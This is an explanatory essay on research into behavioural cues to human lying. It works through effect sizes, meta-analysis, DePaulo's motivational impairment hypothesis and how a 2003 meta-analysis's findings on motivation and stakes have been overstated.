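# How Motivation and Stakes Affect the Cues to Human Deception

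## What a deception cue is and what it means for stakes to strengthen one

A deception cue is a behaviour that differs, on average, between people who are lying and people who are telling the truth. Psychologists have looked for such cues for half a century, mostly by having students lie or tell the truth in a laboratory and comparing how the two groups talk, look and move. The belief that behaviour gives liars away is far older. *Reading Lies*, by Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag, traces it to a claim of about 900 BC that liars shiver and fidget, and quotes Freud's remark that a man whose lips are silent "chatters with his finger-tips". Experiments have given the belief little support. Most of the behaviours studied are unrelated to lying, and most of the others differ only slightly between liars and truth tellers.

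Critics reply that laboratory lies are too trivial to show anything. A student who misstates her opinion for course credit loses nothing if nobody believes her, but a suspect in a murder inquiry may lose his freedom. Since the 1980s, some psychologists have held that people who badly want their lies believed give themselves away through their face, body and voice, even as their words stay as convincing or become more so. If they are right, the faint cues found in the laboratory are a poor guide to police interviews and courtrooms. Testing the claim requires stating it precisely, because high stakes could make liars nervous while nervousness remains just as poor a sign of lying.

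### Lies, cues and motives

Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, use a 1981 definition of deception as an act intended to give another person a belief that the deceiver considers false. Deception therefore depends on what the speaker believes and intends, so a witness who sincerely misremembers the colour of a car is not deceiving anyone. For this reason, Hartwig and Bond excluded studies of false memories, unless the participants knew their account was untrue, and studies of lies told in imagined situations. In most experiments, the experimenter selects at random who will lie, and requests or permits the lie. These sanctioned lies still count as deception because the definition does not require that the liar chose to lie, though the person telling one has less reason to feel guilty than someone who lies on their own initiative.

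Verbal cues are features of the words themselves, such as how many details an account contains or how plausible it is. Nonverbal cues are everything else an observer can see or hear, including gaze, movement, and features of the voice such as pitch and pauses. A few cues are both verbal and nonverbal, such as "verbal and vocal immediacy", which is roughly how direct and personal a speaker seems, as opposed to distant and evasive.

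Motivation is how much the speaker wants to be believed. An incentive is what somebody offers or threatens to create that motivation. It may be instrumental, such as ten dollars for a convincing performance, or identity-relevant, which means that it ties success at lying to the speaker's competence or image. An experimenter offers an identity-relevant incentive by mentioning that skilled liars do well in their careers. Stakes are what a speaker, whether lying or telling the truth, stands to gain if the listener believes her and to lose if the listener does not.

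An experimenter controls the incentive but can only infer the motivation. Ten dollars may not motivate a well-off student, and a sceptical one may not believe the claim about careers. Participants in the comparison group, who are promised nothing, may already be trying as hard as they can, since few people enjoy performing badly on camera. To show that an incentive worked, the experimenter has to ask participants how much they wanted to succeed, or measure their effort in some other way, and compare the two groups. Psychologists call this a manipulation check. Without one, a finding of no difference could mean either that motivation does not affect the cues or that the incentive did not affect motivation.

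The same uncertainty affects reviews of the research, where coders must judge motivation from written reports. Hartwig and Bond sorted groups of speakers into high motivation (16 samples), moderate motivation (41) and "no special motivation (beyond an experimental instruction)" (86). Their tables shorten the last label to "no motivation", which overstates what was coded. A second rater recoded 20 of the documents and agreed with the first on motivation 90% of the time, the lowest agreement for any category. In the 16 high-motivation samples, experimenters had offered the speakers nothing. These speakers were mostly people covering up a crime, typically during a criminal investigation, and they were coded as highly motivated because of what they plainly had to lose.

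### How large a cue is

Researchers express the strength of a cue as an effect size, d. They subtract the truth tellers' average from the liars' average and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average. If liars average 3.2 on a nervousness scale, truth tellers average 3.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.2. The value of d is positive when liars show more of the behaviour than truth tellers and negative when they show less.

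An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Vrij and colleagues report averages near the bottom of that range, 0.25 for nonverbal cues and 0.30 for verbal ones. Even these averages overstate the typical cue's strength, because they cover only behaviours that differed reliably between liars and truth tellers. Twenty-six of the 35 well-studied cues with a nonverbal element showed no relation to lying, as did 10 of the 18 with a verbal element.

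Most people find d easier to understand as a percentage of correct judgments than as a number of standard deviations. Suppose that liars' and truth tellers' scores on the cue each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and that lies and truths are equally common. If we set the truth tellers' average at 0 and measure scores in standard deviations, the liars' average is d. The most accurate way to judge statements by this cue alone is to call every score above d/2, the midpoint between the two averages, a lie. The share of truth tellers who score below the midpoint is Φ(d/2), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given value. By symmetry, the same share of liars score above it, so overall accuracy is Φ(d/2).

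| Effect size d | Accuracy of the best single cut-off |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52% |
| 0.20 | 54% |
| 0.35 | 57% |
| 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.59 | 62% |
| 0.80 | 66% |
| 0.93 | 68% |

Guessing is correct 50% of the time. If a cue grew almost sixfold, from 0.10 to 0.59, a person relying on it would make ten more correct judgments in every hundred.

The bottom row comes from Hartwig and Bond, who studied formulas that combine several cues. They estimated that if such a formula were applied to statements it was not built on, its predictions would correlate 0.42 with actual lying. They converted this to a d of 0.93 and then to an accuracy of 67.86%. The correlation was higher, 0.52, on the statements used to build the formulas, but part of that is luck, because a formula also picks up chance patterns in the statements it is fitted to.

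The percentages depend on the even split between lies and truths. WISE, a statistics tutorial at Claremont Graduate University, explains that the best cut-off shifts with how common each group is and how bad each kind of error is. In one of its examples, two equally large groups average 50 and 60 with a standard deviation of 5, so d is 2. If both errors were equally bad and both correct judgments equally valuable, the best cut-off would be 55. But the example sets the value of correctly spotting a member of the higher group at 10, against 1 for correctly clearing a member of the lower group and a loss of 1 for either mistake. Those values lower the best cut-off to about 50.7, which wrongly flags about 44% of the lower group. When lies are rare, the best cut-off rises instead. If one statement in ten is a lie and the cue has a d of 0.2, calling every statement true gives the highest accuracy,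 90%, but misses every lie.

### Comparing groups of studies

An experiment with about sixty speakers is too small to estimate an effect of 0.2 precisely, so much of the argument about motivation relies on meta-analysis. A meta-analyst collects the studies of a question, extracts an effect size from each, and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The number of independent estimates in the average is called k, and it counts samples of people rather than statements. Hartwig and Bond had 26,866 statements but a k of 144, because repeated messages from one speaker, or repeated analyses of one sample, are not independent.

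Every such average comes with a confidence interval, usually at 95%. If researchers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. When an interval for d includes zero, the data are compatible with no cue.

Motivation is a possible moderator, meaning a condition that changes the size of an effect. To test this, the analyst splits the studies into those that motivated their speakers and those that did not, computes an average d for each group, and checks whether the two averages differ by more than chance would produce. The usual test statistic is QB, which measures heterogeneity (Q) between groups (B). With two groups, it equals the squared difference between the averages divided by the sum of their squared standard errors, where a standard error measures the uncertainty in an average. Two groups give one degree of freedom, so QB must exceed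 3.84 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The test is needed because a cue can be significant in one group of studies and not in the other without the difference between the groups being significant. Suppose the unmotivated studies give an average d of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.06, and the motivated ones give 0.28 with a standard error of 0.08. Only the first group's interval, −0.02 to 0.22, includes zero; the second group's runs from 0.12 to 0.44. Yet QB is 0.18² divided by (0.06² + 0.08²), or 3.24, which is below the 3.84 needed to show that the cue differs between the groups. If the motivated average were 0.30, QB would be 4.0 and the difference would be significant.

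Passing this test would still not prove that motivation was responsible. The studies were not randomly assigned to their groups, and those with strongly motivated speakers tend to differ in other ways too. In Hartwig and Bond's collection, the strongly motivated speakers were talking in real settings, while most of the others were students.

### Nervous liars and nervous truth tellers

Higher stakes can make people more nervous without making nervousness a stronger cue to lying. In a 2003 meta-analysis, DePaulo and colleagues gave the example of defendants in a murder trial, who are likely to be more nervous than people in traffic court whether or not they are lying. Nervousness is a stronger cue in the murder trial only if liars and truth tellers differ more in how nervous they are there.

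Put numbers on it, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout:

| | Truth tellers | Liars | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| High stakes | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

Here, higher stakes raise everyone's nervousness by two standard deviations. But the cue is as weak as before. With the best cut-off for each setting, 54% of judgments are correct in both.

The best cut-off rises from 3.1 at low stakes to 5.1 at high stakes. An observer who uses 3.1 at low stakes wrongly flags 46% of truth tellers. If she uses the same cut-off at high stakes, she flags about 97% of truth tellers and 98% of liars, and her accuracy falls from 54% to roughly 51%. Moving the cut-off to 5.1 would restore the 54%, but she can only know to put it there if she has seen how honest people behave under the same pressure.

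The table also shows which comparisons can mislead. A researcher who recorded only liars, at high and low stakes, would find a difference of two standard deviations and might report that nervousness gives away high-stakes lies. That difference would let him sort high-stakes lies from low-stakes lies with 84% accuracy, but it would not help him tell lies from truths. To learn whether stakes strengthen the cue, he needs all four cells, so that he can subtract the gap between liars and truth tellers at low stakes from the gap at high stakes. Here the result is zero. If high stakes had instead raised liars to 5.6 and truth tellers to 5.0, d would have risen to 0.6 and the best accuracy to 62%. If pressure made people differ more from one another and doubled the standard deviation, the same raw gap of 0.2 would give a d of only 0.1.

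Two accounts make different predictions about how stakes affect the difference between liars and truth tellers. According to the leakage hypothesis, high stakes arouse emotions such as fear and guilt that liars cannot fully hide, so the difference grows. Vrij and colleagues object that the hypothesis does not explain why truth tellers in the same situation would not feel the same emotions. An innocent suspect, for example, also stands to lose his freedom. According to the rival account, which Hartwig and Bond call context overshadowing, a tense situation affects liars and truth tellers alike, so the difference between them does not change.

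A defender of leakage could reply that truth tellers often trust that their innocence will become apparent if they say what happened, as Vrij and colleagues themselves note. That confidence might keep them calmer than a liar who knows there is something to find, though it may not last in front of a hostile interrogator. Both explanations are plausible, and only measurements of both liars and truth tellers can decide between them.

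A wider gap between liars and truth tellers on one cue does not necessarily make lies easier to detect. Detectability is how accurately human judges, or a formula applied to measured cues, can tell lies from truths, and it depends on all the information available to them. Judges may overlook the stronger cue, or another cue may weaken at the same time. Suppose nervousness has a d of 0.2, lack of detail has a d of 0.4, and the two are unrelated. The best combination of them has a d of √(0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.45, which gives 59% accuracy. If high stakes doubled the d for nervousness and halved the d for lack of detail, accuracy would still be 59%.

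## The motivational impairment hypothesis and its first experiments

Bella DePaulo, a social psychologist at the University of Virginia, developed the most detailed argument that strong motivation makes lies easier to detect. In 1983, she, Lanier and Davis predicted that highly motivated speakers' lies would be easier to detect than other lies when judges could see or hear the speaker, but harder when judges had only the words. DePaulo and Kirkendol named this the motivational impairment effect in 1989. The prediction about words distinguishes it from the simpler idea that pressure makes people lie badly, which implies that their lies should also be less convincing in writing.

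In experiments of this kind, judges rate how sincere or truthful each statement seems. One way to express how detectable a group's lies are is to subtract the average rating of its lies from the average rating of its truths. If truths average 6 and lies average 5, the gap is 1. According to the hypothesis, motivation widens this gap for judges who have sound or video and narrows it for judges who read a transcript. The argument has five premises:

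1. Liars who want more badly to succeed are more aroused, and they try harder to control how they come across.
2. People can control their words better than their voice, face and body.
3. The extra effort therefore improves a liar's words, while arousal and too much self-control spoil the rest.
4. Motivation does not affect truth tellers in the same way, or not as strongly.
5. Observers notice the difference.

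The prediction depends on all five. For instance, if strong motivation made honest speakers and liars look worse by the same amount, the gap between their ratings would stay at 1.

### The theories behind it

The oldest source is Ekman and Friesen's 1969 work on leakage, which is unintended behaviour that reveals what a speaker is trying to hide. On this account, people leak most through the behaviours they control least. According to *Unobtrusive deception detection*, people in Western cultures are most aware of their facial expressions and control them best, so their hands and legs should reveal more. DePaulo ranked words as easier to control than the face, hands or legs.

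In 1981 Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal proposed four causes of leakage: arousal, negative emotion, the mental effort of lying, and attempts to control one's own behaviour. Strong motivation could increase all four. A liar who faces serious consequences may feel afraid and more aroused, think harder about his story, and watch himself more closely. But these causes can have opposite effects on the same behaviour, since fear might make him fidget while self-control makes him sit still. Burgoon and Floyd (2000), in *Testing for the motivation impairment effect during deceptive and truthful interaction*, give fidgeting as an example of what motivated liars may leak, whereas Woodworth, Hancock and Goorha, in *The Motivational Enhancement Effect*, associate the effect with stiffness and fewer hand movements. A researcher who accepts both explanations could count either more movement or less as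 support for the hypothesis. Judges' ratings avoid that problem, but they do not show which behaviour gave the liar away.

Ekman's later work concentrated on emotion, above all the fear of detection. In 1985 he argued that fragments of a frightened liar's expression can appear even if he tries to mask it. In *Why do not we catch liars*, he writes that only high-stakes lies are likely to arouse fear, guilt, excitement or "duping delight", the liar's pleasure in fooling someone. He adds that these emotions may disrupt the liar's thinking and lead to evasive, implausible and stumbling accounts, so high stakes could make a lie less convincing when judged by its words alone. This is hard to reconcile with DePaulo's motivational impairment hypothesis, which predicts that high stakes should make the words more convincing.

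DePaulo also drew on Baumeister's 1984 work on choking under pressure, the tendency to perform worse when success matters more, to explain why trying harder could backfire. People are mostly unaware of the separate movements that make up a natural manner, so a liar who tries to control them deliberately is likely to fail. She thought this strategy especially risky for people who do not usually pay much attention to themselves. Burgoon and Floyd point out, however, that choking applies to all kinds of social performance, not only deception. It explains why a motivated liar might look unnatural, but not why an equally motivated honest speaker would look any better.

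### How well supported the premises were

The first premise, that more motivated liars are more aroused and more controlled, was largely an assumption. Burgoon and Floyd note that most of the early experimenters did not check whether their incentive had changed anyone's motivation. When the results matched the predictions, the experimenters took that as evidence that the incentive had worked.

In a later study, *Factors that facilitate or impair kinesic and vocalic nonverbal behaviors* (2020), liars reported more motivation, negative arousal, mental effort and self-control than truth tellers did. This fits the premise but doesn't show how liars who care more differ from liars who care less, which is what the premise is about.

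Woodworth and colleagues made the relevant comparison in 2005, with 148 students who talked in pairs. They told half of the speakers that lying well predicts success in social life and in jobs such as consulting, and that it was therefore important to make their partner believe their lies. Afterwards the speakers rated how important it had been to deceive their partner, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had heard the claim averaged 5.22 and the others 4.24, a difference of roughly d = 0.6 when calculated from the reported statistics. The incentive did increase motivation, but even the "low motivation" speakers averaged above the midpoint of the scale.

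There was much better evidence that words are easier to control than voice, face and body. DePaulo (1992), in *Nonverbal Behavior and Self-Presentation*, gives several reasons. A speaker and a listener hear the same words, but the speaker cannot see her own face as the listener does, and her voice reaches her own ears by a different route. Sudden fear sets off facial movements automatically, and nothing comparable makes a frightened person utter a fixed set of words. Anyone who wants to say a particular word can usually just say it. By contrast, fewer than 10% of adults can deliberately raise their eyebrows and pull them together as frightened people do, a figure that comes from Ekman. (That figure is about faking fear, though, and a nervous liar has the opposite problem.)

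DePaulo also reports that people have more trouble controlling their tone of voice than their face when they lie. Consistent with this, Streeter (1977), in *Pitch changes during attempted deception*, found that the voices of 32 male students were higher on average when they lied than when they told the truth.

Still, DePaulo's review contains plenty of evidence that people can control their nonverbal behaviour quite well. In virtually every study she found, people could use their face, voice or body to convey a state they were not in. Observers even read posed expressions more easily than spontaneous ones. In a 1989 study, experienced salespeople praised products they disliked, and judges who could generally detect less practised liars failed completely with them. Telling the judges to listen to the tone of voice, which usually helps, made no difference. So the premise holds as a rough ranking,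 but people vary a good deal, and a practised liar may have much more control over her voice than a student lying on camera for the first time.

The third premise, that effort improves the words and worsens everything else, is central to the argument but had the least direct support. In *Effects of Motivation and Modality on Nonverbal and Verbal Behaviors*, Burgoon (2015) says that researchers working on the motivational impairment effect had not tested how motivation relates to speakers' behaviour. They had inferred the behaviour from how well judges detected lies. If judges with video detected motivated lies more easily than judges with transcripts, the researchers concluded that the speakers' nonverbal behaviour had deteriorated.

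DePaulo suggested several reasons why a motivated liar's manner might deteriorate. She has more emotion to hide, and if she suppresses her movements and expressions to hide it, she may look as if she is hiding something. If she tries to control everything at once, she has to direct movements she is not aware of. According to Woodworth and colleagues, DePaulo's team also considered that motivated liars might concentrate so heavily on their words that they neglect the rest of their behaviour. Memorising the story should reduce the impairment if the cause is divided attention, because the liar could then spare some attention for her manner. If the cause is fear, memorising it would help only to the extent that it made her less afraid.

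Behaviour under high stakes can help identify lies. In *Face, Voice, and Body in Detecting Deceit*, Ekman, O'Sullivan and colleagues used voice pitch and two kinds of smile to predict whether each of 31 people was lying, with 86% accuracy. But the study had no comparison group with less at stake, so it cannot show that motivation produced the cues.

DePaulo concluded that observers do notice the difference, but only slightly. They generally believe the feelings and opinions that liars fake, although they find lies a little less truthful than truths. In Woodworth and colleagues' results, for example, listeners gave their partners' truths an average of 7.72 on a scale from 0 to 10 and their lies 6.86, which is still well towards the truthful end. When these researchers report that judges "detected" lies more easily, they mean a difference between average ratings like this one, not that most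 judges recognised a lie as a lie.

That leaves the premise about truth tellers, for which the experiments themselves provided the main evidence.

### The experiments of 1981 to 1991

Krauss (1981) and DePaulo, Lanier and Davis (1983) each compared a high-motivation group of speakers with a low-motivation group. According to Woodworth and colleagues, the highly motivated liars in the 1983 study were more successful than the less motivated ones when judges had only a typed, word-for-word transcript, but less successful when judges could also see and hear the speakers.

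This reversal is the strongest early evidence for the hypothesis, which explains why the incentive made people's lies more convincing in the transcript but less convincing on video. Being flustered would not by itself explain the improvement in the transcript, and trying harder would not by itself explain the decline on video.

Another possible explanation is that incentives change which lies people tell. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiment, speakers rated their own truthfulness from 0 to 10 on every topic, including those on which they were supposed to be honest. The highly motivated speakers averaged 5.30 and the others 5.92, so the incentive seems to have made people somewhat less truthful overall. If something similar happened in the earlier experiment, the motivated speakers may have told bolder, more complete lies that read well but were harder to act out. A researcher could rule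 this out by having both groups tell the same lie.

In *Telling ingratiating lies* (1985), DePaulo, Stone and Lassiter had men and women give a listener their opinions on four controversial issues. Each speaker sincerely agreed with the listener on one issue, sincerely disagreed on another, pretended to agree on a third (the ingratiating lie) and pretended to disagree on the fourth. Separate groups of judges then rated the sincerity of each statement from a transcript, the sound alone, silent video, or video with sound. Every group judged the same statements, so apart from chance differences between the judges, any differences between the groups came from what the judges could see and hear.

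Judges detected ingratiating lies more easily than pretended disagreement, particularly when the listener was attractive. The difference was greatest for judges who could see the speaker. Judges also detected lies more easily when the speaker was talking to someone of the opposite sex, and this difference was greatest in the three channels that included voice, face or body. Women's lies were easier to detect than men's.

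DePaulo argues that people fake positive attitudes more successfully than negative ones because everyday life gives them far more practice. If so, ingratiating lies, in which people pretended to agree, should have been harder to detect, but they were easier. This suggests that something interfered with a well-practised skill, and wanting to please the listener is a plausible explanation. However, these results mainly concern nonverbal behaviour. The hypothesis requires motivated lies to be both easier to detect on video and more convincing in transcript, and lies to the opposite sex could have met the first condition without meeting the second.

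DePaulo, Kirkendol, Tang and O'Brien found a similar pattern in 1988, in a paper subtitled *Replications and extensions*. Judges with access to nonverbal cues again more readily detected lies told to listeners of the opposite sex. Speakers again seemed less sincere when the listener was attractive, whether they were lying or telling the truth.

In their 1989 summary of the programme, DePaulo and Kirkendol argued that motivated liars fail because they try too hard to control everything they say and do. Trying to be passive does not help either, because it makes people come across as inhibited and uptight. In 1992, DePaulo restated the conclusion that the more people want to get away with a lie, the more their nonverbal behaviour gives it away.

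In 1991, DePaulo, LeMay and Epstein studied how the importance of success and expectations of success affect deception. DePaulo cites this experiment as evidence that people led to expect success tend to convey the impression they want. She suggests that confident people may stay calmer, or may watch the listener's reactions instead of their own behaviour. If so, wanting to succeed is most harmful when people doubt that they will. Psychologists explain social anxiety in a similar way, as arising when people badly want to make an impression and are unsure that they can. An incentive that stresses how much depends on lying well could raise both the desire and the doubt, and an experimenter who measured only the desire would attribute the whole effect to it.

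### Motivation inferred from the listener

The 1985 and 1988 experiments provide much of the evidence. For their main comparisons, DePaulo and her colleagues assumed that people are keener to make a good impression on someone of the opposite sex, or on someone attractive, and treated those conversations as the high-motivation ones. These comparisons did not depend on offering an incentive to only some speakers.

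The experiments support the claim that lies to the opposite sex are easier to detect, but they don't show that motivation is the reason. It is reasonable to assume that speakers are more motivated with the opposite sex, since wanting an attractive stranger's approval may well be a stronger and more natural motive than anything an experimenter can create with a claim about careers. But students may also be shyer with the opposite sex, or less used to talking to them. They may smile more, look away more, or flirt, and a judge could take any of these for insincerity. The listener may also behave differently, and the speaker may respond to that. To attribute the effect to motivation, the researchers would have needed to show at least that speakers wanted more to convince listeners of the opposite sex, and that the lies of the speakers who wanted it most were the easiest to detect.

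The two supposed signs of motivation also gave different results. Lies were easier to detect when speakers talked to someone of the opposite sex. Speakers with an attractive listener seemed less sincere whether or not they were lying, and in the 1985 study this effect was largest for judges who had nonverbal cues. Such a drop in apparent sincerity doesn't necessarily make lies easier to tell from truths, just as higher stakes can make everyone more nervous without making nervousness a better cue.

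If the listener's sex and attractiveness both raise motivation, both should have widened the gap between liars and truth tellers. Either one of them is a poor sign of motivation, or motivation does not reliably affect liars more than truth tellers. In the hypothesis's defense, attractiveness did widen the gap for one kind of lie, since ingratiating lies were especially easy to detect when the listener was attractive. Attractiveness may matter most for these lies, because a speaker gains more from agreeing with an attractive person than from contradicting one. But this is a narrower claim than the original hypothesis, which covers any lie the speaker badly wants to get away with.

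In 1992, DePaulo cites four works for the claim that motivation makes lies more obvious. One is the 1989 summary, and two are these experiments with different listeners. The fourth is the 1983 experiment, so the evidence that speakers in a high-motivation group become easier to detect on video and harder to detect on paper comes from a single comparison.

DePaulo acknowledged that strong motivation can also impair the nonverbal behaviour of truthful people. Socially anxious people fidget, stutter and leave long silences, even when they have nothing to hide. Later critics built on this possibility with the idea of context overshadowing.

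## What the 2003 meta-analysis of cues found about motivation

By the end of the 1990s, researchers had measured the behaviour of enough liars and truth tellers for DePaulo to test how motivation affects that behaviour. She had earlier inferred the effect mostly from judges' ratings. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) collected 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from 120 samples of speakers. Reviewers still treat this meta-analysis as the main source on whether nonverbal behaviour gives liars away.

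There were eight or nine estimates per cue on average, but researchers had studied some behaviours many times and many others only once or twice. DePaulo and colleagues had enough data to combine the estimates for 88 cues. The median absolute effect size, which ignores whether liars showed more or less of the behaviour, was 0.10. An observer who used a cue of that strength with the best possible cut-off would judge 52% of statements correctly. In *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) cite the result as evidence that the differences between liars and truth tellers are "minute at best".

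Liars were somewhat less forthcoming than truth tellers, made a more negative impression, were more tense, and told less compelling stories with fewer ordinary imperfections. In the abstract, DePaulo and colleagues add that the cues were "more pronounced" when people were motivated to succeed, especially when the motive concerned their identity rather than money. This claim is one reason many psychologists believe that high stakes expose liars, but the data support it much less than its wording suggests.

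### Why the theory predicts stronger cues

In diary studies that DePaulo ran in the 1990s, students reported telling about two lies a day, and few of these lies troubled them. DePaulo and colleagues therefore did not assume that lying is usually distressing. According to her self-presentational theory, liars, much like honest people, show a selected side of themselves to make a particular impression. A job applicant who truthfully says she enjoys teamwork also chooses her words, watches her manner and hopes the interviewer believes her. Since honest and dishonest applicants both want to seem honest, they should behave alike in most respects.

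A liar has two disadvantages. She knows that her claim is false, so she may have qualms about it and make it with less conviction. She also tends to have less material. An applicant who lies about having worked in a team has no memories of it, so her answer may be short and vague. If she prepares it in advance, it may also be too tidy, because she will leave out the small corrections and admissions of forgetting that honest people make without thinking.

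These disadvantages are slight for an everyday lie. Someone who praises a friend's cooking feels little guilt and has done it many times before, so the theory predicts faint cues, which is consistent with a median of 0.10. Motivation should increase the disadvantages, because a motivated liar has more reason to fear exposure and tries harder to control her behaviour.

The theory predicts the strongest effects for identity-relevant incentives. If an experimenter says that skilled liars do well in their careers, a failed lie reflects badly on the speaker's competence, whereas if the incentive is ten dollars, the speaker only misses out on the money. DePaulo and colleagues also expected stronger cues when people lie about their own transgressions, because such lies come with more guilt and fear of exposure.

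This reasoning explains why liars' behaviour might deteriorate, but it does not imply that their words improve, which the motivational impairment hypothesis also requires. It also assumes that truth tellers cope better under the same pressure, perhaps because they believe what they are saying and have real memories to support it.

### Thirteen cues with and without an incentive

To test the prediction, DePaulo and colleagues divided the studies by whether the experimenter had given speakers an incentive to succeed. Only 13 cues had enough estimates in both groups to compare, and five differed reliably between the groups. The table below lists these five along with tension, which did not differ reliably but which later writers have often cited. The last column gives the change in each cue's strength, ignoring the cue's sign.

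| Cue | d without an incentive | d with an incentive | Change in d | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice pitch | −0.02 | 0.59 | +0.61 | +0.57 |
| Eye contact | 0.09 | −0.15 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| Non-ah speech disturbances | 0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Filled pauses | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.22 | +0.04 |
| Self-fidgeting | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Nervousness or tension | 0.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

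Filled pauses are sounds such as "um" and "er". Non-ah disturbances are the other interruptions in speech, such as stutters, repeated words and unfinished sentences. Self-fidgeting means touching or scratching one's own body.

Of the five cues that changed reliably, only pitch became much more pronounced. Pitch was useless for telling lies from truths without an incentive, but with one, liars' voices were higher than truth tellers' by 0.59 standard deviations, enough for 62% accuracy with the best cut-off. The other four cues changed direction and stayed about as weak as before. Liars made slightly more eye contact than truth tellers when unmotivated and slightly less when motivated. Speech disturbances were, if anything, a marginally weaker cue with an incentive.

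When a cue's relation to lying reverses with motivation, averaging all the studies together cancels the opposite effects and makes the cue seem unrelated to lying. The reversal doesn't help an observer much, though. With the best cut-off, judging by eye contact gives about 52% accuracy for unmotivated speakers and 53% for motivated ones. The observer would also have to know how motivated the speaker is, because treating extra eye contact as a sign of lying is slightly less accurate than guessing when the speaker is motivated.

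Across all 13 cues, the median strength rises from 0.08 without an incentive to 0.12 with one. That is a 50% increase, but it raises the accuracy of an observer using the best cut-off only from 51.6% to 52.4%, which is less than one additional correct judgment in every hundred. The median gives little weight to the large increase for pitch, so a reader who thinks a lie catcher needs only one strong cue may object to using it. But DePaulo and colleagues made a general claim about cues, and the strength of the typical cue hardly changed.

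### Is the result for pitch reliable?

The higher pitch of motivated liars is the meta-analysis's best support for the idea that motivation makes liars give themselves away through their nonverbal behaviour. A plausible mechanism is that fear and arousal tighten the muscles of the larynx, which raises the pitch of the voice. DePaulo had also already concluded that liars have particular trouble controlling their voices.

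However, the estimate of 0.59 and the −0.02 it is compared with each rest on only six samples, so one unusual sample has a lot of influence. If the six samples behind the 0.59 counted equally and one had produced a d of 1.5, the other five would have averaged only about 0.41. That would still be a much stronger cue than most, but an observer relying on it would be right 58% of the time.

A difference of 0.59 standard deviations is also hard to hear. If the average pitch of the men in a group had a standard deviation of 20 hertz, liars' voices would be about 12 hertz higher than truth tellers', and two honest men would often differ by more than that. A listener who knows how a man normally sounds could make better use of the cue, but only if she has heard him speak truthfully in an equally tense situation.

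Because the meta-analysis ran 13 tests, some of its significant differences could be due to chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 13 independent comparisons would produce at least one significant difference about 49% of the time even if incentives had no effect. They would produce five or more only about three times in ten thousand. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the whole set of results but a serious possibility for any one of them. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence against chance, because the comparisons are not independent. Researchers often count "ums" and stutters in the same recordings, so one unusual group of speakers can affect both results.

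Even differences too large to be due to chance may have causes other than the incentive, because researchers who offer one may also choose different lies, ask different questions or use a more sceptical listener.

### Smoother speech from motivated liars

Higher pitch and less eye contact are roughly what one would expect from a nervous liar, but the results for speech and fidgeting are not. Liars stuttered, said "um" and fidgeted slightly more than truth tellers when they had no incentive, and slightly less when they had one. If strong motivation makes people perform worse under pressure, motivated liars should have stumbled over their words more than unmotivated ones.

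A defender of the motivational impairment hypothesis could call this overcontrol. A liar who concentrates on appearing honest might suppress her fidgeting so much that she looks stiff, and speak so carefully that she sounds rehearsed. But the hypothesis also requires these changes to make her lie easier to detect. Most people expect liars to fidget and stumble over their words, so an observer who relies on that belief would find the motivated liar more convincing on these cues.

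The self-presentational theory explains this better, because it already predicts that liars' stories will lack ordinary imperfections. A speaker who plans her account and delivers it carefully may well say "um" less often than someone who is remembering as he talks. Her motivation would then have made her more fluent, even as the pitch of her voice rose.

An effect size describes only the gap between liars and truth tellers, so these figures could mean that incentives made liars more fluent or that they made truth tellers more hesitant. For filled pauses, the gap was 0.09 without an incentive and −0.13 with one. If the average for truth tellers without an incentive is set at 0, liars without an incentive average 0.09. If the incentive left truth tellers at 0, motivated liars must have averaged −0.13 and so become more fluent. But the gap would also be −0.13 if the incentive raised truth tellers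 to 0.22 and left liars at 0.09, no more fluent than before.

Deciding between these explanations requires the separate averages of all four groups. If honest people say "um" more often when a lot depends on being believed, the premise that motivation doesn't affect truth tellers is wrong. An observer who takes their hesitation for lying would then misjudge honest people more often when mistakes do the most harm.

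### How a difference in tension became significant

The increase in tension, from 0.15 to 0.35, is the result that best fits the popular picture of the frightened liar. It is also the one that researchers have most plainly overstated. The test statistic, QB, was 3.0, short of the 3.84 needed for significance. The standard error of the increase is therefore 0.20 divided by √3.0, or about 0.115, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the increase of −0.03 to 0.43. The data are therefore compatible with no increase at all, and also with a cue that becomes several times stronger. (Self-fidgeting changed by the same amount, 0.20, and passed the test because its estimates were more precise.)

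In 2012, Frank and Svetieva, who argue that emotion plays an important part in serious lies, cited the tension figures as if the difference were significant. They give overall effects of 0.27 for nervousness and 0.26 for voice tension, which they describe as two behaviours associated with fear. They then say that DePaulo and colleagues found significantly larger effects under high motivation, 0.35 for nervousness and 0.59 for pitch. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) quote the passage in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States* without correcting the error.

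They are right about pitch but wrong about nervousness. The passage also switches from voice tension, which is how tense a speaker sounds, to pitch, which is how high the voice is. A reader could easily conclude that voice tension rose from 0.26 overall to 0.59 under high motivation, but the 0.59 is for pitch.

Frank and Svetieva add that the effects under low motivation were "statistically 0". Even if the confidence interval for an effect of 0.15 includes zero, that is no reason to treat the effect as zero when comparing it with 0.35. Doing so makes an uncertain increase of 0.20 look like evidence that the cue exists only when motivation is higher.

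From these figures they infer that effect sizes rise as experiments come closer to the high stakes of police work. But the comparison is mostly between laboratory speakers who were offered an incentive and those who were not. A difference between students with no incentive and students with a small one cannot establish what happens to a suspect facing prison, especially if the effect size for one of the two cues may not have risen at all.

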